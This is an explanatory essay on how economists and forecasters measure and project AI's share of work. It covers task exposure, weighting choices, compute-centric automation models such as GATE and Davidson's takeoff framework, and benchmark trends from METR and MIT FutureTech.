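# How much research and economic work AI systems will do as their capabilities rise

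## What does it mean to say that AI does a share of the work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, draft reports, answer customers' questions and carry out parts of scientific research. Some of this is work that people did before, and some is work that nobody did. Economists, AI companies and forecasters try to estimate the share of human work that AI does today and the share it will do as the systems become more capable. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or computer code in reply to instructions. An agent is a large language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and take many steps in a row without a person's help.

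The first question is how AI's share of the work grows with its capability, for example, whether a system that can handle tasks twice as long does twice as much of the work. The second is what a given share implies for output, wages and the pace of research, including research on AI itself. If AI does half the work, it doesn't follow that half the workers will lose their jobs or that output will double, in large part because "share of the work" can mean several different things.

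### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology usually count tasks. A task is a unit of work with a definite result, such as a processed insurance claim or a felled tree, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) recounts how David Autor and two co-authors popularised this view in 2003. Between 1960 and 1998 the US economy moved away from routine tasks and towards analytic and interpersonal ones, overwhelmingly within occupations. People kept their job titles but did different work, so a count of jobs would have missed most of the change. Similarly, AI tends to be useful for some of a person's tasks and useless for the rest.

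The list of tasks nearly always comes from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides the American labour market into 1,016 occupations. Its *Task Statements* file (August 2026 release) contains 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. Massage therapists, for example, give massages, develop treatment plans, keep treatment records and refer clients to other therapists. Workers rate the tasks of their own occupation for relevance, importance and frequency. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of them call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5; the others are "supplemental". O\*NET does not record how long a task takes, which is an important omission.

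The list also describes American workplaces in American terms, and Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that it has no separate category for data workers, the people whose labour goes into building AI systems. They also doubt that every job can be divided into tasks. A study that adds up the tasks on a list leaves out judgement, trust between colleagues and knowledge that nobody has written down.

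### Exposure, success, adoption and automation

"AI can do half of the tasks in this job" might refer to what AI could do, how well it does the tasks, whether anyone uses it for them, or whether it has replaced a person.

The claim about what AI could do concerns exposure, which is a judgement that AI could do a task or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition: a task is exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, applied this rule to written task descriptions, without anyone trying the tasks. About 15% of US workers' tasks counted as exposed with the model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built around it.

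Exposure figures depend heavily on the rater. Lund and colleagues report on a 2026 replication by Yin and co-authors, who gave the same rubric to three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) also objects that raters return a score without explaining how they reached it, even though the judgement is hard. A model that can add up the prices, for example, handles only one of several steps in "taking customers' orders". An exposure figure is best read as an informed opinion about feasibility. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their measure does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that displaces one, and warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation.

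A success rate is the fraction of actual attempts at a task in which AI's result meets a stated standard, so it depends heavily on the standard and the choice of tasks. GDPval is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that OpenAI built from realistic job tasks across the US economy. GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts on it, according to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Lund and colleagues note that the best agents of 2025 acceptably completed 2.5% of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, which are drawn from real remote-work projects. Both results are now old and come from different models, but a gap this wide is probably due more to what each benchmark counts as a task and an acceptable result than to a few months of progress.

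Adoption means that someone uses AI for a task. It can lag far behind success. Epoch AI pointed out, for example, that models had matched the experts on GDPval while the economic effects stayed muted. Adoption can also be much more common than automation, in which AI does the task and a person at most sets it and checks the result. In augmentation, a person does the task with AI's help. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. These are self-reports from enthusiasts about models since superseded, and respondents may have read "fully delegate" in different ways. Still, the first figure is about three times the top of the second range, so anyone quoting "AI's share of the work at Anthropic"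 would have had to say which measure they meant.

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, define automation as capital, meaning machines and software, taking over tasks that labour used to do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, add cost to the definition, so that a firm switches a task from people to machines once machines become the cheaper way to do it. AI could therefore do a task flawlessly and still not automate it, if running the AI costs more than paying the person.

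Automating the tasks on a list is also not the same as automating the job. Epoch AI gives the example of podcast interviews, which its staff prepare for by writing questions in advance. If Claude wrote better questions than they do, the hard part would become understanding the questions and asking good follow-ups during the recording. Nobody had thought to list that as a separate task because it had never been the obstacle.

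### The share depends on the weights

Suppose the people in an office do 20 four-hour tasks a week, and AI does another 80 that would each take a person 15 minutes. The long tasks pay 60 dollars an hour, and the short ones pay 30.

| Weighted by | People | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Hours a person would need | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Wages a person would earn | 4,800 dollars | 600 dollars | 11% |

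All three percentages are correct. A press release could say that AI does four-fifths of the office's tasks, and a sceptic could say of the same week that it does a ninth of the work. Even the wage figure overstates AI's share in one respect, because it values the short tasks at what a person would have charged. If AI does them for ten cents each, they cost eight dollars in total, which is under 0.2% of what the office spends on the work.

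Studies of real occupations also have to choose how to weight tasks, and some do it by importance and others by frequency. Eloundou and colleagues gave every core task a weight of 1 and every supplemental task 0.5. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for weighting by time, which gives sharply different estimates for some occupations. With Eloundou's weights, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, but with time weights the figure is 16%, because the exposed tasks are paperwork, which takes up little of the day. The figure for forest and conservation workers falls from 29% to about 4%. For actuaries it rises from 37% to 89%, because the minority of their tasks that are exposed are the calculations that fill most of the day. When the researchers used time weights to redraw the list of the 25 most exposed US occupations, 11 dropped out, nine of them clerical or customer-service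 jobs. Statisticians, economists and computer programmers were among those that replaced them.

These time shares are estimates. O\*NET's surveys record how often workers do a task, but no public dataset records how long it takes each time. So the researchers had a language model pick the longer task in each pair, then solved for durations that fit the resulting ranking and filled a seven-hour day. For 64% of occupations, no solution fit the whole ranking, so they had to drop part of it. They also asked ten or eleven workers in each of five occupations to rank the same tasks, and the workers' rankings agreed moderately well with the model's. The exact figure of 89% for actuaries is therefore somewhat doubtful, but it is much easier to believe the general pattern that quick administrative tasks make up a larger share of a count of tasks than of a working day.

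### The total moves too

A share also depends on the total, and AI changes the total. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each taking an hour. AI then doubles her speed on pull requests and leaves her speed on documents unchanged. She still splits her day evenly, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Measured by the hours each item would have taken before AI, pull requests have risen from half of her output to two-thirds, though they still take up half of her day.

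Much of the extra output may be work that would not have been worth doing without AI. In Anthropic's survey, employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, including dashboards that were nice to have and small repairs that had not been worth the time. METR calls a job that someone does only because AI made it quick a "Cadillac task". *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by an economist at METR, gives the example of its author spending five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. Counted by time saved, he now gets 16 hours of work out of an eight-hour day, half of it AI's. But he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, so the true gain is much smaller than a doubling. Records of AI use also tend to overstate AI's share because they leave out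 everything people do without it, a limitation that METR (2026) acknowledges in its analysis of coding transcripts.

But technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, and these raise the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) traced new job titles over eight decades and found that most Americans now work in job specialties introduced since 1940. Enough new tasks may not appear in time, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute part of the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement.

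Whether to count new tasks is a modelling decision. Jones and Tonetti keep the set of tasks fixed. "Till the soil" is the same task whether a person does it with a hoe or a satellite-guided tractor does it, and a new invention is only a new way of doing an existing task. They also assume that a task, once automated, stays automated. Under these assumptions, the automated share cannot fall. If the set of tasks instead grows as people take up new kinds of work, the share can fall even while AI improves.

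So a rising AI share need not mean fewer human hours. In the earlier office example, AI does 20% of the work by hours. If next year it does 320 short tasks instead of 80, and the office would never have paid a person to do the extra ones, AI's share rises to 50% and people still work 80 hours. If AI instead takes over five of the long tasks and nothing else changes, its share rises to only 40%, but people lose 20 hours of work. Which case a real firm resembles depends largely on demand, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Employment can grow if customers want enough of the extra output, but otherwise the firm may make the same amount with fewer people.

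### How easily one task makes up for another

Suppose a household washes its clothes in a machine and dries them on one clothesline. A machine that washes twice as fast produces very little extra dry laundry, because the line is full. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. Washing and drying have an elasticity close to zero. A tumble dryer does the same job as the clothesline, so more of one readily replaces the other and the elasticity between them is high. Below the threshold of 1, the scarce task limits output however plentiful the other becomes.

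What a share implies for output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Cunningham takes a worker whom AI makes five times faster at tasks that used to fill a tenth of the day. Total output rises by about 9% if the elasticity is zero, and by 40% if it is 2. Economists disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1 for tasks across the economy, and treat human tasks as weak links that hold output back. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up tasks that can substitute for other work. Both may be right about their own subject, since a worker can easily make a chart instead of writing a memo, but an economy cannot replace harvesting with accounting.

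The elasticity also affects the share itself. When it is below 1, people spend less of their time on a task as it gets faster, and the slow tasks take up more of the day. AI could then do nearly all the tasks, yet account for a shrinking share of hours and spending as it improves.

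## How do economic models turn rising capability into a rising share of tasks?

To project AI's share of the work, a model needs a rule for how many more tasks AI can do as it becomes more capable. Three models published between 2023 and 2025 use nearly the same rule. They rank tasks by how much computing power AI needs to do them, and assume AI can do every task that needs less than AI developers have. As developers get more computing power, AI can do a larger share of tasks. Unless otherwise noted, the shares in this section weight all tasks equally and describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for those tasks.

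### Effective compute

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A count of operations misses much of AI's progress, because better algorithms get the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method halves the operations needed for a given result, the same computing power provides twice the effective compute. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper behind one of the three models, collects estimates of how long better algorithms take to halve the operations needed, ranging from 8 months for language models to 16 months in an older study of image recognition.

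Developers need compute to train an AI system and more compute each time it runs. They train it only once, because they can copy the finished system freely. The three economic models differ in which of these compute requirements they use to rank tasks. Korinek and Suh, whose model is the simplest, prefer to rank a task by the compute a machine needs to carry it out. The other two models rank it by the compute needed to train an AI that can do it.

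### Whether the list of tasks has an end

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into "atomistic" tasks much smaller than those on O\*NET's list. Teaching economic theory is a single O\*NET task, which they split into recalling the theories, preparing slides, working out what a student's question means, reading the faces in the room and many other steps. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can do.

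An automation index, I, marks the hardest task that machines can do at a given time. It grows at a constant rate g:

I(t) = I₀ × exp(gt)

The automated share is Φ(I), the fraction of tasks whose complexity is below I. Korinek and Suh assume how I grows, so the interesting part of their model is the shape of Φ. They compare two main shapes.

In the first, complexity has no upper limit. They use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of ever harder tasks:

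Φ(I) = 1 − exp(−λ log I)

The number λ sets how thin the tail is. Because log I rises steadily, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and some tasks always remain. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, that fraction is 1%, and output grows by about 2% a year, much as it has in rich countries over the past century.

The second shape has an upper limit. Human brains have finite computing capacity, so the hardest task that people can do should have a finite requirement, M. Korinek and Suh spread tasks evenly on a logarithmic scale up to that limit:

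Φ(I) = log I / log M

The share now rises by the same number of percentage points every year and reaches 100% after a fixed number of years. They chose 20 years for one scenario and 5 for another because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Because these timelines are inputs, the model provides no evidence for them.

All the scenarios start with machines of every kind doing 61% of tasks. After 20 years, that share reaches 68% in the business-as-usual scenario, where wages keep rising, and 100% in the slower of the two bounded scenarios, where wages collapse. A fourth scenario combines the two patterns. AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks, then slowly takes over a long tail of others, which might be tasks that law or custom reserves for people.

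### The width of the gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how much time would pass between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, so an hour of well-paid legal analysis counts for more than an hour of badly paid data entry. His percentages exclude physical work.

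His central quantity is the "effective FLOP gap", the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks and the amount needed for 20%. His best guess in his summary post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, is 10,000. He interpolates the requirements for the percentages in between.

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the length of the transition is

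years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

At tenfold growth a year, a gap of 10,000 takes four years to cross. A gap of 100 would take two years, and a gap of 100 million would take eight. The compute needed for full automation affects when the transition happens. A wider gap makes the transition more gradual, and if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, AI also starts doing a substantial share of the work earlier.

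Davidson's own forecast is about three years, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Crossing a gap of 10,000 in that time requires average growth of more than 20-fold a year. Growth speeds up in his framework because investors spend more as AGI approaches and because AI takes over some of the research that improves chips and algorithms, a feedback loop examined in a later section. Epoch AI, which wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran its simulations, describes a web version in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* where readers can enter a different gap.

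### GATE and its loop from output to investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, extends the same idea to the world economy. Korinek and Suh assume a growth rate for the automation index, whereas in GATE the growth of effective compute depends on how much the economy invests in it. GATE has three modules that feed into one another.

The AI development module models how investment increases effective compute. Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Better algorithms get more out of every chip already in use, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. Several factors slow this growth. Research gets harder as efficiency rises, 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and the cost of expanding supply rises steeply when the expansion is fast. The module also caps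 total computing at a level set by how much heat the Earth can get rid of.

The automation module turns effective compute into work. Economists distinguish an extensive margin, which is how many kinds of task AI can do, from an intensive margin, which is how much of each task it does. On the extensive margin, the automated share f stays at its starting value f₀ until effective compute C reaches a threshold S, and then follows

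f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/S) / log(T/S)

where T is the effective compute needed for full automation. By default f₀ is 10%, T is about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, and S is roughly a millionth of T. GATE's gap is therefore about a hundred times as wide as Davidson's best guess, though the two don't start from quite the same share of tasks. Extra compute at the time of use can partly make up for a smaller training run. In the default settings, a hundred times more compute for running a model is worth ten times more for training it, up to a limit.

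GATE measures the amount of AI labour on each task in "digital workers", calculated as the compute running on the task divided by the compute needed to match one human worker. The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ operations per worker per year and the hardest need 10²⁴. The model starts with 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI, enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only ten thousand on the hardest, even if an AI able to do it had already been trained. AI can therefore automate a large share of tasks while AI labour is still scarce on the difficult ones.

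The macroeconomic module turns work into output. With the default settings, its production function is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where Y is world output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant for the general level of technology. W combines the amounts of work done on all the tasks:

W = (∫ w(i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here w(i) is the number of human and digital workers on task i, and tasks beyond the automated share have only human workers. The default ρ is −0.65, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and the tasks that AI can't yet do therefore limit output.

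An imaginary planner then divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. More investment in AI produces more effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises output. The planner can reinvest part of the gain in AI.

Epoch AI reports that the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. The technical paper estimates that actual spending on compute in 2024 was about $200 billion. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows by roughly 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3%.

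Epoch AI itself calls the instant jump in investment unrealistic and advises against reading any of these results as precise predictions. The planner invests so heavily partly because it knows in advance that full automation will come and pay off, which no real investor knows. GATE also lets software replace people in physical work without extra equipment such as robots, which makes automation look easier than it is. But it leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which lowers its growth figures. The results are most useful for showing how strongly expectations of full automation could drive investment, and are weak evidence about when automation will happen.

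### A worked example

Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks today and effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is close to the growth rate the estimates above would give. Korinek and Suh cite a doubling of the computing power behind leading systems roughly every six months, or about fourfold a year. Multiplying that by a 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives about tenfold growth.

Here are three guesses about how much effective compute the other 80% of tasks require. In the narrow case, their requirements are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the next four factors of ten, which matches Davidson's gap of 10,000. The share after t years is then 20% + 20% × t, up to 100%. In the wide case, the requirements are spread over eight factors of ten, so the share is 20% + 10% × t, again up to 100%. In the endless case, there is no hardest task, and each tenfold increase in effective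 compute brings a tenth of the remaining tasks within reach, so the share is 100% − 80% × 0.9^t.

| Year | Narrow | Wide | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 42% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 100% | 70% | 53% |
| 6 | 100% | 80% | 57% |
| 7 | 100% | 90% | 62% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Effective compute follows the same path in all three columns, so by this measure AI is equally capable in each. By year 4 it can do either all the tasks or fewer than half, depending only on the choice of distribution, which is a guess. In the endless case, the share of tasks AI can do reaches 90% after 20 years and never reaches 100%.

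With a mixture, as in Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, the share rises quickly at first and then slowly. If half the weight goes to the narrow case and half to the endless one, the share rises from 20% to 74% in four years, then gains only nine percentage points in the next four. If effective compute only tripled each year, every path would keep its shape but take about twice as long.

The wide and endless columns differ by only two points after a year. Measurements of AI's share are far too rough to detect that difference. For example, three AI raters using the same rubric for exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Several years of data might therefore fit both a future of full automation and one in which people keep a third of the tasks.

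### What the ranking takes for granted

Nobody has observed the distribution of task requirements, and even the models' starting shares of automated tasks are inferred. Korinek and Suh begin at 61% because that value, together with their other settings, reproduces workers' actual share of national income. GATE begins at 10%, mainly because that value fits the historical share of world output spent on computing. The two models define automation somewhat differently, but a sixfold difference in their estimates for the present is a reason to doubt their predictions.

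The endpoint is even less certain. GATE takes its figure for full automation from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the computation in human brains and in evolution. GATE permits values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, a range that takes eight years to cross at tenfold growth a year. The paper also describes its evidence for the gap as weak.

The modellers mainly reply that users can vary the assumptions. Korinek and Suh offer scenarios without attaching probabilities to them. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner considers several possible automation curves. The curves agree up to a point, after which some level off, and the planner learns which is right only as automation proceeds. This makes investment more cautious, but the true curve in that setting always reaches full automation, so the setting can't show what would happen if automation levelled off.

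Compute may also be the wrong scale for predicting the order in which tasks will be automated. The best argument for it is that AI performance has closely followed computing power for a long time. *GATE* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the computers then used for machine vision were 1.6 million times less powerful than the brain's visual cortex. At the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive around 2016. The match is striking, but this is a single forecast about a single ability, picked out after the event. It is little evidence of whether accountancy and nursing will be automated in the order that their compute requirements suggest.

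*GATE* lists several things its measure leaves out. A shortage of training data may hold up some tasks, especially physical ones, where data is expensive to gather. Some algorithmic advances make existing abilities cheaper without adding new ones, yet a single number treats both as the same kind of progress. The paper also cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations.

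That limit could matter for GATE's default run. Suppose algorithms reach the default ceiling of a 10,000-fold improvement, and extra compute at the time of use adds its maximum factor of about 300. Full automation would still need a training run of around 10³⁰ ordinary operations, which is within the range where the limit may start to apply. The GATE paper justifies relying on compute on the grounds that few other factors predict AI progress as well, and that nobody yet understands the alternatives well enough to model them. This is a fair reason to use compute in a model, but it doesn't make the resulting dates more reliable.

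All three models rank tasks in a single order of difficulty, so an AI that can do a given task can also do every easier one. Real tasks differ in several ways at once, and AI has progressed more slowly in physical work than in desk work. Korinek and Suh reply that the compute each task requires can account for much of this difference. Moravec observed that some things people find effortless, such as seeing, take an enormous amount of computation, while arithmetic that people find hard takes a machine almost none. On their view, walking over rough ground comes late in the order because it is complex, even though it feels easy. *GATE* concedes more. It says that separating manual from cognitive tasks would be desirable, but that there are no good measurements of the value of physical tasks or of how robots would perform them.

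The line also contains a fixed set of tasks, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that technology keeps creating new ones. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. This answer is coherent, but nobody has a list of atomistic tasks, so nobody can check what share of them AI does today.

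Finally, machines may not do every task they are able to do. Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways to account for this. One extension adds a second distribution for the tasks that society chooses to hand over, which can lag behind the tasks that machines could do. Priests, judges and lawmakers, for example, might keep what Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs" long after a machine could match them. The other extension makes compute scarce. If a breakthrough suddenly lets machines do many more tasks, there won't yet be enough chips to do them, so people will carry on with the work until enough have been built.

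## How fast is AI getting better at ordinary work tasks?

The models in the previous section place tasks in a single order of difficulty and assume that AI becomes able to do harder ones as effective compute grows. Researchers can test part of this assumption by giving AI systems realistic tasks, judging the results and repeating the test with newer systems. These tests measure success rates, not adoption. They all show fast improvement, but their results differ widely on how much AI can already do and on whether the tasks that take people longest are also the hardest for AI.

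### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tested an unusually wide range of work, 6,648 tasks from O\*NET's list. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks that a language model could speed up by at least 10%, which came to 63% of the list. GPT-5 then turned these into assignments of about 150 words with all the necessary information. Five of the study's 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment in at most 700 words. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them.

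A score of 7 means the answer meets the minimum standard a manager would accept without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better. Scores of 7 or more count as success in the study.

Across all 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These figures include small and outdated models. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models available succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on tasks of every length from five minutes to 24 hours.

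The more surprising result is how little the length of a task mattered. The curve that best fits all the ratings is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T)))

where P is the chance of success and T is the time a person would need. Mertens and colleagues describe T only as being in "time units", but the unit has to be minutes. The median task takes 2.75 hours. Entered as 165 minutes, it gives a success rate of 60%, which matches the average in the data, but entered as 2.75 hours it gives 71%.

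For a task that takes a person one hour, log₁₀ of the length in minutes is 1.78, which gives log-odds of success of 0.54, or a 63% chance. For a ten-hour task, log₁₀ 600 is 2.78, the log-odds are 0.27 and the chance is 57%. Making a task ten times as long therefore lowers the success rate by only about six percentage points. In half of the 22 job families, including legal and healthcare work, the effect of task length was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

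The best models' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew by about half each year. If that continues, by 2030 AI will succeed at most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time, depending on their length, and will produce work better than an average person's 78% to 91% of the time.

These percentages apply only to the 63% of O\*NET tasks that passed the GPT-4 screen. A 70% success rate on assignments for those tasks would amount to about 44% of the whole list, with every task weighted equally. Many of the tasks that passed are also only partly text. The standard is low, since a 7 means barely acceptable, and the assignments leave out much of what makes work hard. An employee has to find the relevant information, open files, use software and ask colleagues questions, while each assignment provides everything in one paragraph.

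Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. But it's only an upper bound if progress doesn't speed up. The newest models in the study date from August 2025.

### METR's time horizons

METR's results on long tasks are very different. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program usually checks the results. METR fits the same kind of curve as above for each agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

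A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon succeeds about half the time on such tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

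*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Growth has since sped up. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values. Later accounts, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give a doubling time of about four months.

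Ajeya Cotra, whose compute estimates GATE uses, now works at METR. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

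To measure an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR has only guessed how long many of them take humans. Once an agent succeeds at nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends on a few tasks of uncertain length, and one more success could change it by many hours.

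The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

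METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the horizon describes what a newcomer to a project could do in that time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of task that AI can manage in real work. OpenAI's internal figures support him on task length. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, which puts the 50% horizon for that work at three hours or less. In May, METR had put the best model's horizon at 16 hours or more on METR's own tasks. But OpenAI's completion rate had doubled from 23% in March, so progress on real tasks was not slow.

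In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports, and the models did worse at those that need judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

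### Steep and flat success curves

When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own −0.27. A model that succeeds at 63% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 37% of ten-hour tasks with the steeper slope and 57% with the flatter one. They compare progress along a flat curve to a rising tide and progress along a steep curve to crashing waves, because on a steep curve AI goes quickly from failing at a given kind of task to succeeding at it.

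The table below shows a year of progress on a flat curve and a steep curve, both starting at 50% success on one-hour tasks. The flat curve uses the MIT estimates for the best models, which are a slope of −0.31 and odds of success that grow by half each year. The steep curve uses a slope of −1.08 and a horizon that doubles every four months.

| Time a person needs | Flat, now | Flat, a year later | Steep, now | Steep, a year later |
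|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 58% | 67% | 75% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 60% | 50% | 73% |
| 10 hours | 42% | 53% | 25% | 47% |
| 100 hours | 35% | 45% | 10% | 23% |

On the flat curve, the success rate rises by about ten percentage points for tasks of every length. The share of tasks AI can do grows steadily, and people can't avoid the change by moving to longer tasks. On the steep curve, AI looks nearly useless for long tasks until shortly before it can do many of them.

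On a steep curve, how suddenly the total share rises also depends on how similar the tasks are in length. In the MIT data, 80% of tasks take between half an hour and 25 hours, a 50-fold range. If AI systems always succeeded at tasks below their horizon and always failed at tasks above it, a horizon that doubles every four months would cross that range in under two years. In METR's data, success falls much more gradually as tasks get longer, and even in the table's steep columns, success on one-hour tasks rises only from 50% to 73% in a year. The table may understate the speed of the change, though, because the slope for a single model is probably steeper than one fitted to many models at once.

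Comparing doubling times is misleading when success rates fall with task length at different slopes. The MIT study's doubling time is 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, even though its success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When the slope is shallow, a small rise in success greatly increases the task length that AI can complete at a given success rate. With METR's steeper slope, the same yearly growth in the odds of success would give a doubling time of more than nine months.

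The horizons also stop being a useful measure of progress. By the MIT estimates, the best models of late 2025 had a 50% horizon on the order of 1,000 hours, far longer than almost any task in the survey, but an 80% horizon of less than five minutes. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to track the change in success rates.

It is not clear why the slopes differ so much. Mertens and colleagues rule out some explanations. METR's suite includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changes its slope only to −0.99. Workers in the MIT study estimated how long the tasks take, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

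They think the kind of work matters more. METR's tasks tend to have one correct result, which a single mistake can ruin, whereas an ordinary office assignment has many acceptable answers. The OpenAI figures fit this explanation. They come from real research tasks, and success fell from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, which is even steeper than METR's slope.

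But the subject can't be the whole explanation, because computer and mathematical work has a slope of only −0.29 in the MIT data. The format probably matters too. A worker reading a 700-word answer can easily miss the kind of error that would make a program crash, and a ten-hour assignment whose answer fits into 700 words may have left out most of the work.

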